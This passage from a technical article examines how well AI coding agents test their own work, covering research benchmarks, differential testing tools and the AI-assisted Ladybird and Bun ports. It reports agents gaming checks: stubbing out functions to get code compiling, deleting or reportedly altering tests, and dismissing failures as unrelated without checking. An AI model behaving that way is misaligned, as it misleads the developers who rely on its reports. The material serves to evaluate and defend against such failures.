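The mocked test is even weaker. Python's `patch` function replaces the real log with a mock that accepts almost any call. If someone misspelled `append` in `write_audit`, the real log would raise an error, but the mock would accept the call. This test is *over-mocked* because it replaces the log it is supposed to check.

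The copied test has an assertion, and its name and layout look sensible. But the log was empty when the agent ran the program, so the test passes only if the log is empty.

A better test takes its expected values from the requirements. Here, `recent_order` is an order for 100 and `second_order` is a recent order for 50:

```python
def test_each_refund_adds_its_own_entry():
    audit_log.clear()
    refund(recent_order, 100)
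    refund(second_order, 50)
    assert audit_log == [(recent_order.id, 90), (second_order.id, 45)]
```

| Test | Original program | `write_audit` emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Only runs the code | Passes | Passes |
| Mocks the log | Passes | Passes |
| Copies the current output | Fails | Passes |
| Uses the requirements | Passes | Fails |

Using two different order amounts also catches the `deduct_fee` stub that always returns 90, because the log would show 90 for the order of 50.

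### Grading tests by removing the code

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to grade agents on 90 test-writing tasks in open-source projects. The agent receives a description of what to test and submits its tests with a list of them. The grader runs these tests on the working code, where they must pass. It then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and runs the tests again, when they must fail or crash.

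A language model also checks that the agent's list is accurate and that the tests cover the cases experts consider essential. A task counts as solved only if the tests pass all of these checks. GPT-5.4 did best in Codex, its maker's own agent software, where it solved 44% of the tasks on average over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 39%.

In one of its failures, GPT-5.4 tested a function in paperless-ngx, a document manager, that applies a rule to incoming mail. The test used messages that had already been seen, so the function had nothing to do. It asserted that the function returned 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. All three assertions still held when the grader replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`. The experts' reference tests used messages that required action. One required the function to reduce the mailbox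 from three messages to one, which the `return 0` version can't do.

GPT-5.4's assertions were correct, and a test like this can catch a function that does too much. The refund program also needs such a test, to check that a refused refund adds no audit entry. That test would still pass if `write_audit` were empty, so it must be paired with one that requires an entry. A reviewer who finds a vacuous test should therefore look for the paired test before deleting it.

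Tests that pass the stub check, like those that pass extreme mutation, can still fail to detect that part of a function is missing. Raghavendra and colleagues found that even the strongest model's tests passed the stub check more often than they satisfied the experts' list of required cases. The agents usually tested what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged.

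### Agents compared with developers

A low benchmark score doesn't show that agents write worse tests than people. Pasternak and colleagues compared agents' tests with developers' tests on 240 open-source projects, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed the developers' tests and had three agents write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They then ran each suite against the same sample of up to 120 small mutants per project.

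Vacuous tests were identified by replacing function bodies with stubs and counting the tests that still passed. The mutation scores in the table include equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, so even a perfect test suite could score below 1.

| Measure | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score, all 240 projects | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.724 | 0.625 |
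| Mutation score, 90 small projects | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.674 |
| Mutation score, 90 medium projects | 0.817 | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.616 |
| Mutation score, 60 large projects | 0.752 | 0.647 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Vacuous tests, all projects | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The agents did better than the developers overall, but their lead shrank as projects grew. Codex scored slightly below the developers on the large projects (5,000 to 10,000 lines), which are still small for commercial software.

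The agents' average rate of vacuous tests was 0.5 percentage points lower than the developers', with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. So the study found no clear difference, even though the agents had instructions to write only assertions that would fail if the behaviour changed.

The agents' advantage came partly from writing more tests. Claude Code's tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of production code each, compared with 8.5 for developers' tests. Codex was the exception, at 11.6 lines per test.

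These results are encouraging for a team that wants to add tests before it changes an existing program, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that tests its own work. The agents in this study tested other people's finished code, which had already passed its developers' tests, so an expected result copied from the program's output was usually right. A mutation score also wouldn't reveal a feature that had already disappeared.

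Translating tests was less reliable. Pasternak and colleagues gave the agents 50 C++ projects, each with a Rust version, and asked them to translate the C++ tests. The translated tests killed fewer mutants than the originals in 55% of projects. The instructions allowed agents to skip any test they could not translate because the Rust program behaved differently. This is risky because a lost feature may be the cause of the difference. A team that ports a program should at least ask for a list of the skipped tests and the reason for each.

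### Tests in real projects

Those experiments told the agents to write tests, but in everyday work the agent often has to decide whether to write any. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of these, 4,387 changed program code and the rest changed only tests. Among the 4,387, 49.6% also changed a test file.

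The researchers could measure coverage only for accepted pull requests in projects they managed to build. For pull requests that included test changes, they measured coverage with and without those changes.

| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with coverage results | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with test changes | 64 | 605 |
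| Average coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage with the agent's test changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's test changes raised coverage | 23 (36%) | 136 (22%) |

In 65% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. In many of the Java pull requests, new tests could not increase coverage of the changed lines because the existing tests already ran all of them. That was uncommon in Python. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a coverage gain added tests that did not cover the lines the agent had changed.

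Tests cannot catch mistakes in lines they don't run, and such lines made up the largest share of changes in error handling. Tests did not run 81% of the 1,356 changed Python lines in error-handling blocks, or 86% of the 43 in Java. An agent that makes `write_audit` ignore database errors is changing this kind of code.

Agents also seem to use mocks more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) covers over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects, including 48,563 that agents wrote or co-wrote. Of the agents' commits, 23% changed test files, compared with 13% of the others. When a commit changed test files, it added a mock 36% of the time if an agent had worked on it and 26% of the time otherwise.

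The study searched for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". It did not check whether the tests asserted anything about those mocks, so it doesn't show that the agents' tests were over-mocked. A mock of the mail system that counts messages and the useless mock of the audit log would each count as one mock. The comparison group may also include unlabeled commits by agents.

*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found a median of two assertions in agents' tests and one in people's, in TypeScript projects where agents had been especially active. It also concluded that agents' tests improved coverage about as much as people's did, but that conclusion rests on 531 commits in three projects, and agents wrote only 59 of them. The study included no mutation testing, so it does not show whether the extra assertions catch more faults.

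Some of the tests agents write can't fail when a result is wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examined six models, mostly from late 2025, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The tests the models wrote while working contained more value-printing statements than assertions. Printing the audit log could help an agent that reads the output and knows what should be there, but the test would pass whatever it printed.

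Writing these tests made little difference to success. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 83% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 0.6% and solved 71.8%. When the researchers changed four models' instructions to encourage or discourage test writing, success rates barely moved.

### What an agent's own passing tests predict

Two benchmarks measure how much more someone who receives the software should trust it when the agent reports that its own tests pass. They do this by running hidden tests on the same code.

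*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation and builds on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

On average, the ten models in the study completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. A chain counts as complete if the final program passes all the hidden tests. Within the chains, the models completed 66% to 84% of the requests.

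Much of the drop from 95% to 51% comes from failures compounding across requests. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 in a row only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. The agents completed slightly under 40% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The 51% figure is higher because it also counts chains in which the agent later fixed what it had missed or broken.

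A controlled comparison gives better evidence that unnoticed mistakes cause further failures. After an agent unknowingly failed a request, Cuadron and Gupta gave it the next request on its own faulty code and, separately, on the developers' correct code. Three models failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code, although for one of them the difference could be due to chance. When the earlier code was correct, it made little difference whether an agent or a developer had written it.

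A language model classified 4,787 failed requests. It attributed 28% to agents breaking working behaviour they had not been asked to change, and another 14% to agents leaving out part of the specification. The agents mostly broke features they had built earlier in the chain.

In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are functions that modify other functions. It searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve and found that the latest commit had added them. It had written that commit itself, in a conversation it could no longer see. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned the decorators, which broke two hidden tests from the earlier request. A behaviour list would have shown which behaviour to keep.

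These classifications are rough. In an earlier sample, two model judges agreed on the exact label only 55% of the time. A second model also re-ran the doubtful cases and concluded that 795 of the 4,787 failures came from flaws in the benchmark, where hidden tests were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for that request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Most submissions followed a passing run. The study's figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for the rest, so the two groups differ by less than one percentage point.

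*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak signal on harder tasks. Its 73 tasks span four programming languages. Each task has 2 to 10 stages, in which the agent builds one feature and then extends it. Ten agents each worked through a task in one continuous session, without receiving the results of the hidden tests.

| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
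|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| Last run passed, but the previous stage had failed the hidden tests | 24.5% |

The gap between passing and failing runs is 7.5 points, and it narrowed to 5 points when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. So when tests written by the agent pass, a reviewer should be only a little more confident in the code. Passing tests are weakest as evidence when the agent is already building on a mistake. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

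An agent's tests can cover the right behaviour but check for the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests had exercised every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests had failed. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied the first result that the agent got wrong, so vague specifications don't seem to explain most of these failures.

The agents also explained away failures they did see. The last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or existed before them. It had confirmed this in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the stage's starting code.

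### Comparing the remedies

Teams can have a different person or agent write the tests, stop the coding agent from changing existing tests, confirm that each new test can fail, or check the result from outside the program. The table shows how these remedies apply to the refund program with the body of `write_audit` removed.

| Remedy | Would it expose the missing entry? | What could still go wrong |
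|---|---|---|
| A separate author writes tests from the specification | Yes, if the specification includes R4 | The author misreads or overlooks R4 |
| The agent cannot edit existing tests | Only if one of them checks the entry | Nobody ever wrote that test |
| Each new test must fail when the entry is missing | It would reject all three faulty tests | The test fails for an unrelated reason |
| Someone outside the agent's session checks the result | Yes, if they look at the log | They check only the payment |

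A separate author should write the tests from the behaviour list and the names and inputs of the functions, without seeing the new code, so there is no output to copy. This author could be a person, another model or a new session of the same model. Pasternak and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis as evidence that generated tests can inherit mistakes from code the model wrote itself.

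The evidence for writing tests from the specification is stronger than the evidence for having a separate author write them. Haeri's experiments, in which the test writer received a checklist of rules, showed a large gain. Pasternak and colleagues saw a smaller gain when they told Codex to take expected results from an explicit contract or an independent calculation. Across 41 projects, its mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, and vacuous tests fell from 3.9% to 3.6%. The same instructions also told Codex to list all the source files and measure coverage, and the researchers ran the new version only once, so the gain may have had another cause. Neither study isolates the effect of having a separate author.

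A new session or a second opinion is not enough by itself to catch an agent's mistakes. BOBA-Bench used a fresh conversation for every request, and its agents still missed their earlier mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta also had ten models judge finished implementations, half of them correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Judging finished code differs from writing tests without seeing it, but these results are a good reason to ask the second model for a test that anyone can run instead of a verdict.

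*Protected test files* stop an agent from weakening an assertion to get a pass. The team can make the files read-only or reject any change that touches them. *SWE Atlas* checks for edits to test files when grading refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), but doesn't measure the effect of this check. Agents do delete tests. In Java pull requests where the agent's test changes didn't raise coverage, though it could have risen, Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 new ones. Some of the deletions may have been right, so someone with authority over the specification has to be able to change the protected files.

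*Confirming that a new test first fails* takes little effort and works no matter who wrote the test. For a new feature, the team runs the test before anyone writes the code. For an existing feature, the team temporarily removes the behaviour and runs the test, as in mutation testing. Cuadron and Gupta, as well as Wang and colleagues, require their hidden tests of new behaviour to fail on the old reference code and pass on the new. They use this rule to build their benchmarks and do not test whether agents that have to follow it produce better software.

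The test must also fail for the right reason. Suppose `write_audit` doesn't exist yet and an agent writes this:

```python
def test_write_audit():
    write_audit(recent_order, 90)
```

The test for `write_audit` fails because Python can't find the function, and it passes as soon as the agent adds a version that does nothing. The team can catch this problem by adding the empty function before running the test. A useful test will still fail, because the log has no entry.

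The most direct evidence is for an outside check. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models and was clearly above zero for seven. But the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

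More specific feedback worked better. In a separate experiment with two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Occasional false alarms did little harm. Completion fell by at most 2 points when the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten.

This experiment checked the agent's work against the developers' own hidden tests, which an ordinary team doesn't have. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that users try out a feature before requesting anything that builds on it, and tell the agent what they saw. For the refund program, that means paying a refund and then opening the audit log and the customer's inbox.

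## Comparing the old program with the new one

An ordinary team has no hidden tests, but if it is changing an existing program, it usually still has the old version. In *differential testing*, the team runs both versions on the same inputs and examines every difference in behaviour. It doesn't have to work out the right result for each input, because the old version provides it. The method suits refactorings, rewrites and ports (translations into another programming language), which should all preserve most of the old behaviour.

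### The procedure

The team first chooses inputs, including requests the program should refuse and situations in which something fails. It then gives each version its own copy of the environment, with the same settings, clock and starting data. It has to reset both copies before each comparison, or an earlier difference could cause later ones.

For each input, the team records what the program did as well as what it returned. That includes errors, new or altered files, messages to other systems and changes to the database. For the refund program, a short function is enough:

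```python
def observe(version, order, requested):
    version.audit_log.clear()
    version.mailer.sent.clear()
    try:
        result = version.refund(order, requested)
    except Exception as error:
        result = type(error).__name__
    return result, list(version.audit_log), list(version.mailer.sent)
```

`version` is either the old or the new program, and each has its own mock mail system. The function reads the log and the messages even after an error, so it also shows what the program did before it failed.

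Suppose an agent has emptied `write_audit` and `email_customer`. Each cell gives the old program's result and then the new one's.

| Input | Returned value | Audit entries | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for 100 on a 5-day-old order for 100 | 90, 90 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Request for 150 on a 5-day-old order for 100 | 90, 90 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Request for 100 on a 30-day-old order for 100 | 90, 90 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
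| Request for 100 on a 45-day-old order for 100 | Error, error | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both versions return the same value on every row. More inputs would not change that, because both calculate the refund in the same way. The loss of R4 and R5 shows only in the audit entries and emails, and only when the program pays a refund.

Some differences come from chance, because two runs of the same program can produce different times, random numbers or orderings. The team should therefore also compare two runs of the old version. Any difference between them is noise, which the team can remove by setting the clock to a fixed time or by blanking out the part that varies. It should blank out as little as possible. For example, if the real audit log includes the time of each entry, the team can safely ignore the times, but ignoring the whole log would hide the loss of R4.

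Finally, someone sorts the remaining differences into intended and unintended. A pure refactoring should produce no differences. If the shop had asked for a 60-day limit, the new version should start paying refunds on 45-day-old orders, with an audit entry and an email for each. A missing audit entry for a 5-day-old order would still be unintended. Writing down the expected differences before the run makes it harder to explain away an unexpected one.

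### Where the inputs come from

*Traffic replay* records requests from real use and sends them to both the old and new programs. *Saved-output tests*, also called snapshot tests, store the old program's results in a file and compare later versions' results with them. A tool can also generate random inputs, or a language model can read the change and write tests for it. The table compares these methods for the refund program.

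| Source | Likely to reach | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded requests | Whatever customers really do, documented or not | Events that did not occur during the recording, such as a failed email |
| Saved outputs | Cases that somebody stored while the old program ran | Effects that nobody stored, such as audit entries |
| Random inputs | Unplanned combinations of age, sum paid and sum requested | Exact boundaries and long sequences of events |
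| Generated tests | The changed functions and the limits visible in their code | Effects that the tests neither print nor check |

Random orders would quickly expose the `deduct_fee` stub that always returns 90, because few of them should result in a refund of exactly 90. But if the tool chose ages evenly between 0 and 365 days, only one order in 366 would be exactly 30 days old.

Replay needs careful isolation so that replayed refunds don't pay or email anyone twice. Saved outputs are most useful when the team is about to retire the old system and won't be able to run it again. The team then has to decide in advance which effects to save, because a file of refund amounts can't show whether the old program kept a log.

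### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a rewrite has lost 5% of a program's behaviours, and the team checks *n* behaviours chosen independently at random. Each check has a 95% chance of picking a behaviour that survived, so the chance of finding none of the losses is 0.95ⁿ. The team needs 59 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

If the rewrite has lost a share *f* of the behaviours and the team accepts a risk *α* of missing all the lost ones, the team needs at least *ln α / ln(1 − f)* checks.

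| Share of behaviours lost | Checks needed for a risk below 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The new program could therefore still be missing behaviours after 59 matching results. If a program with 1,000 behaviours had lost 20 of them, 59 checks would still miss all 20 about 30% of the time. The calculation also covers only the chance of finding at least one loss, and finding every loss, or a particular one such as R4, takes many more checks.

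The assumptions are hard to meet. A team rarely has a complete list of behaviours to choose from, and convenient inputs tend to test the same ones repeatedly. For example, 59 refunds on recent orders would cover only a few behaviours. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a loss in the behaviour it tests. If checks detected only half of these losses, the team would need 119 of them, and if they compared only returned values, no number of checks would reveal the missing audit log. The 59 checks are best treated as a minimum for a well-designed random sample.

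### Testora and the stated purpose of a change

Most code changes are meant to alter the program's behavior, so a tool that reports every difference produces many false alarms. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, which compares each difference with what the developers said they were trying to do.

Testora starts with a pull request for a Python project. It gives a language model the changed code and asks for up to 40 short programs that might behave differently before and after the change. Testora builds the two versions in separate containers (isolated environments), runs each program in both, and compares the printed output and any error messages. It reruns the programs that show a difference and discards those that no longer do. It then shortens each remaining program by removing lines from the end as long as the difference remains.

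A language model then judges the difference, using the pull request's title, description, discussion and code, along with the documentation of the functions involved. It answers five questions:

- Is the difference noteworthy?
- Could chance explain it?
- Does the program use only public functions?
- Are its inputs legal?
- Does the new output match the developer's intent?

Testora reports a difference only if all five answers point to an unintended change.

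In one case, developers of the scientific library SciPy changed how a function handled different kinds of arrays. The description of the change mentioned nothing else, but the function's result for the same 14 numbers rose from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The developers had accepted the change without noticing the different result.

Across four established Python projects, Testora found 19 such regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into working software. Pradel reported the 13 that were still present, and developers confirmed 10 and fixed 8. Some regressions removed functionality, such as a change to marshmallow, a data conversion library, that made it ignore an option users could still set. Testora also found 11 changes that had fixed a bug by accident.

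Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and found that 25 were unintended. Testora detected 15 of the 25 (60%), and 58% of its reports were correct, which implies about 11 false alarms. When the model was asked only whether a difference was intended, it detected 91% of the unintended ones, but only 24% of its reports were correct. A team more worried about losing functionality than wasting review time might still prefer the single question. The default model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now well out of date, so these rates may not hold for current models. A check took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees.

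Testora compares printed output, so in the refund program it would detect that an agent had emptied `write_audit` only if the generated program printed the log as well as the refund. Testora also discards any generated program that ends in an error on both versions, which would exclude most attempts to check what happens after a refused refund.

The stated purpose matters even more when an agent writes the pull request. If the agent's description included "simplifies audit logging", the model might classify the missing entries as intended. The person who asked for the change should therefore write the description that Testora uses, or at least approve it.

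### DiffTestGen and the changed lines

A generated test can't reveal a difference in code that it never runs. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) extends Testora's test generation to deal with this. Many changes affect internal functions that outside programs aren't supposed to call, so DiffTestGen traces calls backwards from the changed function to a public one. It then gives the language model this chain of calls and the relevant documentation.

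After each round of tests, DiffTestGen also tells the model which changed lines no test has run. It measures progress by *union coverage*, which for a single test is:

*union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (changed lines in the old version + changed lines in the new version)*

Including the old version in the coverage measure is important for detecting removed functionality. If an agent deletes the call to `write_audit` from `refund`, the new version has no changed line to run. The deleted line still counts in the old version, so DiffTestGen would try to write a test that reaches it. A test that pays a refund would achieve 100% union coverage, but it would show no difference between the two versions unless it also printed the log.

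Hu and colleagues compared DiffTestGen with Testora on 439 pull requests, using GPT-5-mini for both. They also ran a version of Testora that generated far more tests, to check whether DiffTestGen's advantage came only from generating more tests.

| Measure | Testora | Testora with more tests | DiffTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 14,129 | 66,948 | 15,055 |
| Pull requests with a difference | 251 | 277 | 350 |
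| Average union coverage | 77.1% | 80.7% | 92.7% |
| Cost per pull request | $0.018 | $0.045 | $0.041 |
| Time per pull request | 8.9 minutes | 25.4 minutes | 15.9 minutes |

Most of the gain came from information about how to reach the changed code. Adding only the call routes and documentation to Testora raised the number of pull requests with a difference between the old and new programs from 251 to 330, while adding only the coverage feedback raised it to 261. In one case, a pull request added a single line to an image-processing function, and every test by both versions of Testora failed because the model lacked the function's import path.

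A second set of pull requests brought the study's total to 463, and DiffTestGen found a difference in 78.2% of them. Developers intended most of these differences, so the figure doesn't measure how often the tool detects lost functionality. To see how many differences were faults, Hu and colleagues applied Testora's classifier to a sample of the tests from the 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. The classifier flagged 7 pull requests, and a manual check found real regressions in 5 of them.

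Both tools skip changes that affect more than three source files, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiffTestGen can miss differences that don't appear in output or errors. The tools therefore suit an agent's everyday edits better than rewriting a whole program.

### Ladybird's byte-identical compiler

The developers of Ladybird, an open-source web browser, set a much stricter standard when they used AI agents to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads a JavaScript program, builds a syntax tree (a structured representation of the code) and translates the tree into bytecode, the instructions the engine executes.

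Andreas Kling, Ladybird's lead developer, required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes Kling describing how he steered Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Ladybird (2026) reports identical bytecode and no regressions across 52,898 tests from test262, a JavaScript conformance suite, and 12,461 of the project's own tests. Heise's news report, *Ladybird browser integrates Rust with AI help*, gives the same figures but is not an independent check.

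Matching the old compiler's bytecode is a stronger condition than passing the tests. A test262 program might assert only that a calculation returns 5, and many different translations of the program would pass. Comparing the bytecode checks every instruction in the translation, including those whose effect no assertion examines. If an agent replaced part of the compiler with a stub, the compiler would still have to produce the old bytecode for every test program that used that part.

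The standard worked because a compiler like this always gives the same output for the same input and because the developers wanted no change in behaviour. It is much harder to apply to a program that depends on timing or network traffic. The match also covers only the programs the team compared, so the new compiler could still lack a language feature that none of those programs used.

### Bun's port and its test suite

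Bun is a toolkit that runs, tests and packages JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner therefore has an interest in the project's success, though the account describes several of the port's failures in detail.

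Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust version and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The main measure of success was Bun's existing test suite, which runs Bun from the outside and so works whatever language Bun is written in.

The code had to compile before the tests could run. Sumner reports that the agents took an instruction to get everything compiling as permission to "stub out the functions with compilation errors". They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

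The team merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six platforms. A run on one platform included 60,624 tests and 1,386,826 checks. Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests, and confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

The merged code still contained 19 known regressions, all of which the team later fixed. Sumner says most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The table describes four of the regressions, each with a comparison that might have exposed it.

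| Mistake in the port | What users saw | Comparison that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A required update sat inside a check that release builds omit | Live updating of web pages failed in some React projects | Release builds of both versions, with a file edited while they ran |
| A conversion no longer accepted an odd number of bytes | Bun crashed when it read certain text | Text of random lengths |
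| A placeholder constant of 64 replaced a larger value | Bun failed on some large projects | A project with more than 270,272 long file names |
| The code that adds colours also altered the text it was colouring | A stray letter appeared after a package name | Everything that both versions print on the screen |

The missing update is a lost side effect, and the refund program could lose its audit log in the same way. Suppose an agent wrote this line in `refund`:

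```python
assert write_audit(order, amount) is None
```

The assertion writes the audit entry in an ordinary run. But Python's `-O` option removes every assertion, so if the shop used it in production, the entries would stop. Tests run without the option would all still pass. A team should therefore compare the builds that customers will use, with the settings used in production.

The placeholder is a stub that passed both tests and review. Two agents had reviewed every line, including a comment that described the value as a stand-in until a later phase. The program worked until a project grew too large for that value. A quick search for words such as "stand-in", "placeholder" and "for now" might have found it.

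### Reports after the merge

Outside evidence about the port is limited. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version was already in wide use. In a small differential test, Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, ran the same script on the old and new versions. The old version exceeded 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 repetitions, a difference the developers had wanted.

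Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays complaints that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting errors the Zig version did not have, but it gives no numbers. Sumner's statement about skipped and deleted tests does not rule out altered ones. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen criticises the delayed release, the more than 5,000 open pull requests and the amount of code that bypasses Rust's memory checks, but names no specific regression.

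Nineteen is therefore the number of regressions the team knew about in July 2026, and nobody has published an independent count. Finding more has since become harder. The first stable release of the Rust version, which Jarred, Ciro and colleagues announced in *Bun 1.4* (2026), also adds many features and, by their count, fixes over 2,900 issues, so a comparison with the last Zig version would now show many intended differences. Just after the merge, the new code was supposed to do the same as the old, so most differences would have been worth investigating.

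Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating such a port. Bun's suite made over a million checks in a run and still missed 19 regressions. Ladybird reported no regressions, but its port was far smaller and the compiler's output was easy to compare, so the two projects don't show how much of the difference came from Ladybird's stricter standard.

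### Faults in the old version and rare states

Like a comparison of recovered specifications, differential testing treats the old program as correct, so it can't reveal functionality that program had already lost. A port can also copy old faults. Bun's port copied an error in the Zig code that could make the program write just past the end of a list. The team should therefore check the old program against the behaviour list before relying on it, and decide separately whether to fix any faults.

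Differences that appear only in rare states are harder to find. The version of `write_audit` that ignores database errors matches the original on every input while the database works. Someone has to disconnect the database during a comparison to see the difference. Other losses appear only after a particular sequence of events or with a very large amount of data, as the placeholder in Bun did.

In a serious example described by PentesterLab (2026), a Cloudflare engineer used AI to rebuild much of Next.js, a popular framework for websites, in one week for about $1,100. The original had an undocumented rule that kept responses to logged-in users out of the shared cache, where a website stores pages for reuse. The new version, vinext, lacked this rule, so it could store the first logged-in user's page and serve it to everyone else. The security company Hacktron found the fault when it examined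 vinext.

The original framework was available for comparison, but comparing the two would have revealed the fault only if someone had requested the same page as two different users, one after the other. PentesterLab advises teams to read the security advisories for the original software and turn each one into a test of the rewrite. This is a practical way to find rare states because each advisory describes a situation that has already caused trouble. Teams can find more of these states in the old program's bug reports and error handling.

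A new feature has no old version to compare it with. Researchers who evaluate agents can sometimes compare it with the developers' own solution, as the tool PatchDiff does, but a team that has just requested the feature doesn't have one. Comparing the old program with the new one can still show whether the agent broke anything else while adding the feature. To check whether the feature is complete, the team has to use the specification and the tests based on it.

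## Scoring agents when the visible tests are weak

People usually compare coding agents by their scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, each with tests that determine whether an agent has solved it. The score includes work with missing functionality if the tests are too weak and leaves out correct work if they are too strict.

### How SWE-bench turns tests into a score

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request in which developers resolved a reported issue. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch. It doesn't see the tests the developers added with their fix.

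The benchmark then runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything. A patch solves the task only if it passes every test in both groups. The agent's score is its *resolution rate*, the share of tasks it solves.

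Fixing the earlier bug in the refund program, where refunds crash when an order has no email address, could be one of these tasks. The test the developer added for that bug would be the fail-to-pass test, and the four original tests would be the pass-to-pass tests.

| Patch | Fail-to-pass test | Pass-to-pass tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the email only if there is no address | Passes | 4 of 4 pass | Solved |
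| Deletes `email_customer` and the call to it | Passes | 4 of 4 pass | Solved |
| Skips the email correctly but removes the cap | Passes | 3 of 4 pass | Not solved |

The patch that stops every email gets the same score as the correct one, because no test in either group checks R5.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so it can miss lost functionality even when the project has a test for it. Suppose the shop had a good test of the audit log in a separate file. The developers would have no reason to change that file when they fixed the missing addresses, so the benchmark wouldn't run it, and an agent that emptied `write_audit` would still be counted as solving the task.

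Researchers noticed the weak tests early. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) classified passing patches by hand, but only for one tool. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a human-validated subset of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. To select them, OpenAI hired 93 developers to find tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. The developers were looking for tests that might reject a correct patch, not tests that might accept a wrong one.

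### Comparing passing patches with the developers' fixes

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three tools had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests instead of only those in the changed files, and ignored failures that concerned only coding style. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed, which lowered the tools' resolution rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

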